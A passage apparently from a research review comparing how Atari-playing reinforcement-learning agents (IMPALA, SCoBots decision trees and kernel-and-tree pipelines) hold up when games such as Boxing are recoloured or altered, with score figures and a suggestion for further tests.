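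IMPALA, the most robust of the networks, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. In Boxing, one network fell from 99 points to −1 when its own boxer turned red. Another went from 94 to 80, and a third still scored 96. When the two boxers swapped starting positions, the same three networks scored 57, −53 and −65.

SCoBots' trees lost about 20 percent of their performance overall, the smallest loss of any agent, and less than 30 percent in 9 of the 15 games. This is encouraging for readable policies, but the figures measure each agent against its own original performance, so they don't show which agent scored higher in the changed games. IMPALA, for example, still averaged above the human reference across the variations, despite its large losses.

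The trees also had an advantage over a policy working from images, because they got object positions from the console's memory, where recolouring a boxer doesn't change his position. When the changes affected how a game works, agents with object lists often failed too, including some with readable policies. Tang and colleagues' agent had shown a similar pattern in CarRacing, where it coped with new colours but followed a false lane.

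No one has tested the kernel-and-tree pipelines on these variations. Their kernels have separate weights for red, green and blue, so recolouring a boxer could easily make a kernel output the wrong coordinates, and the tree would then act on them with no sign of an error. Testing the three published pipelines would take very little computing time, because the variations run on the same emulator and the pipelines would not need to be evolved again.
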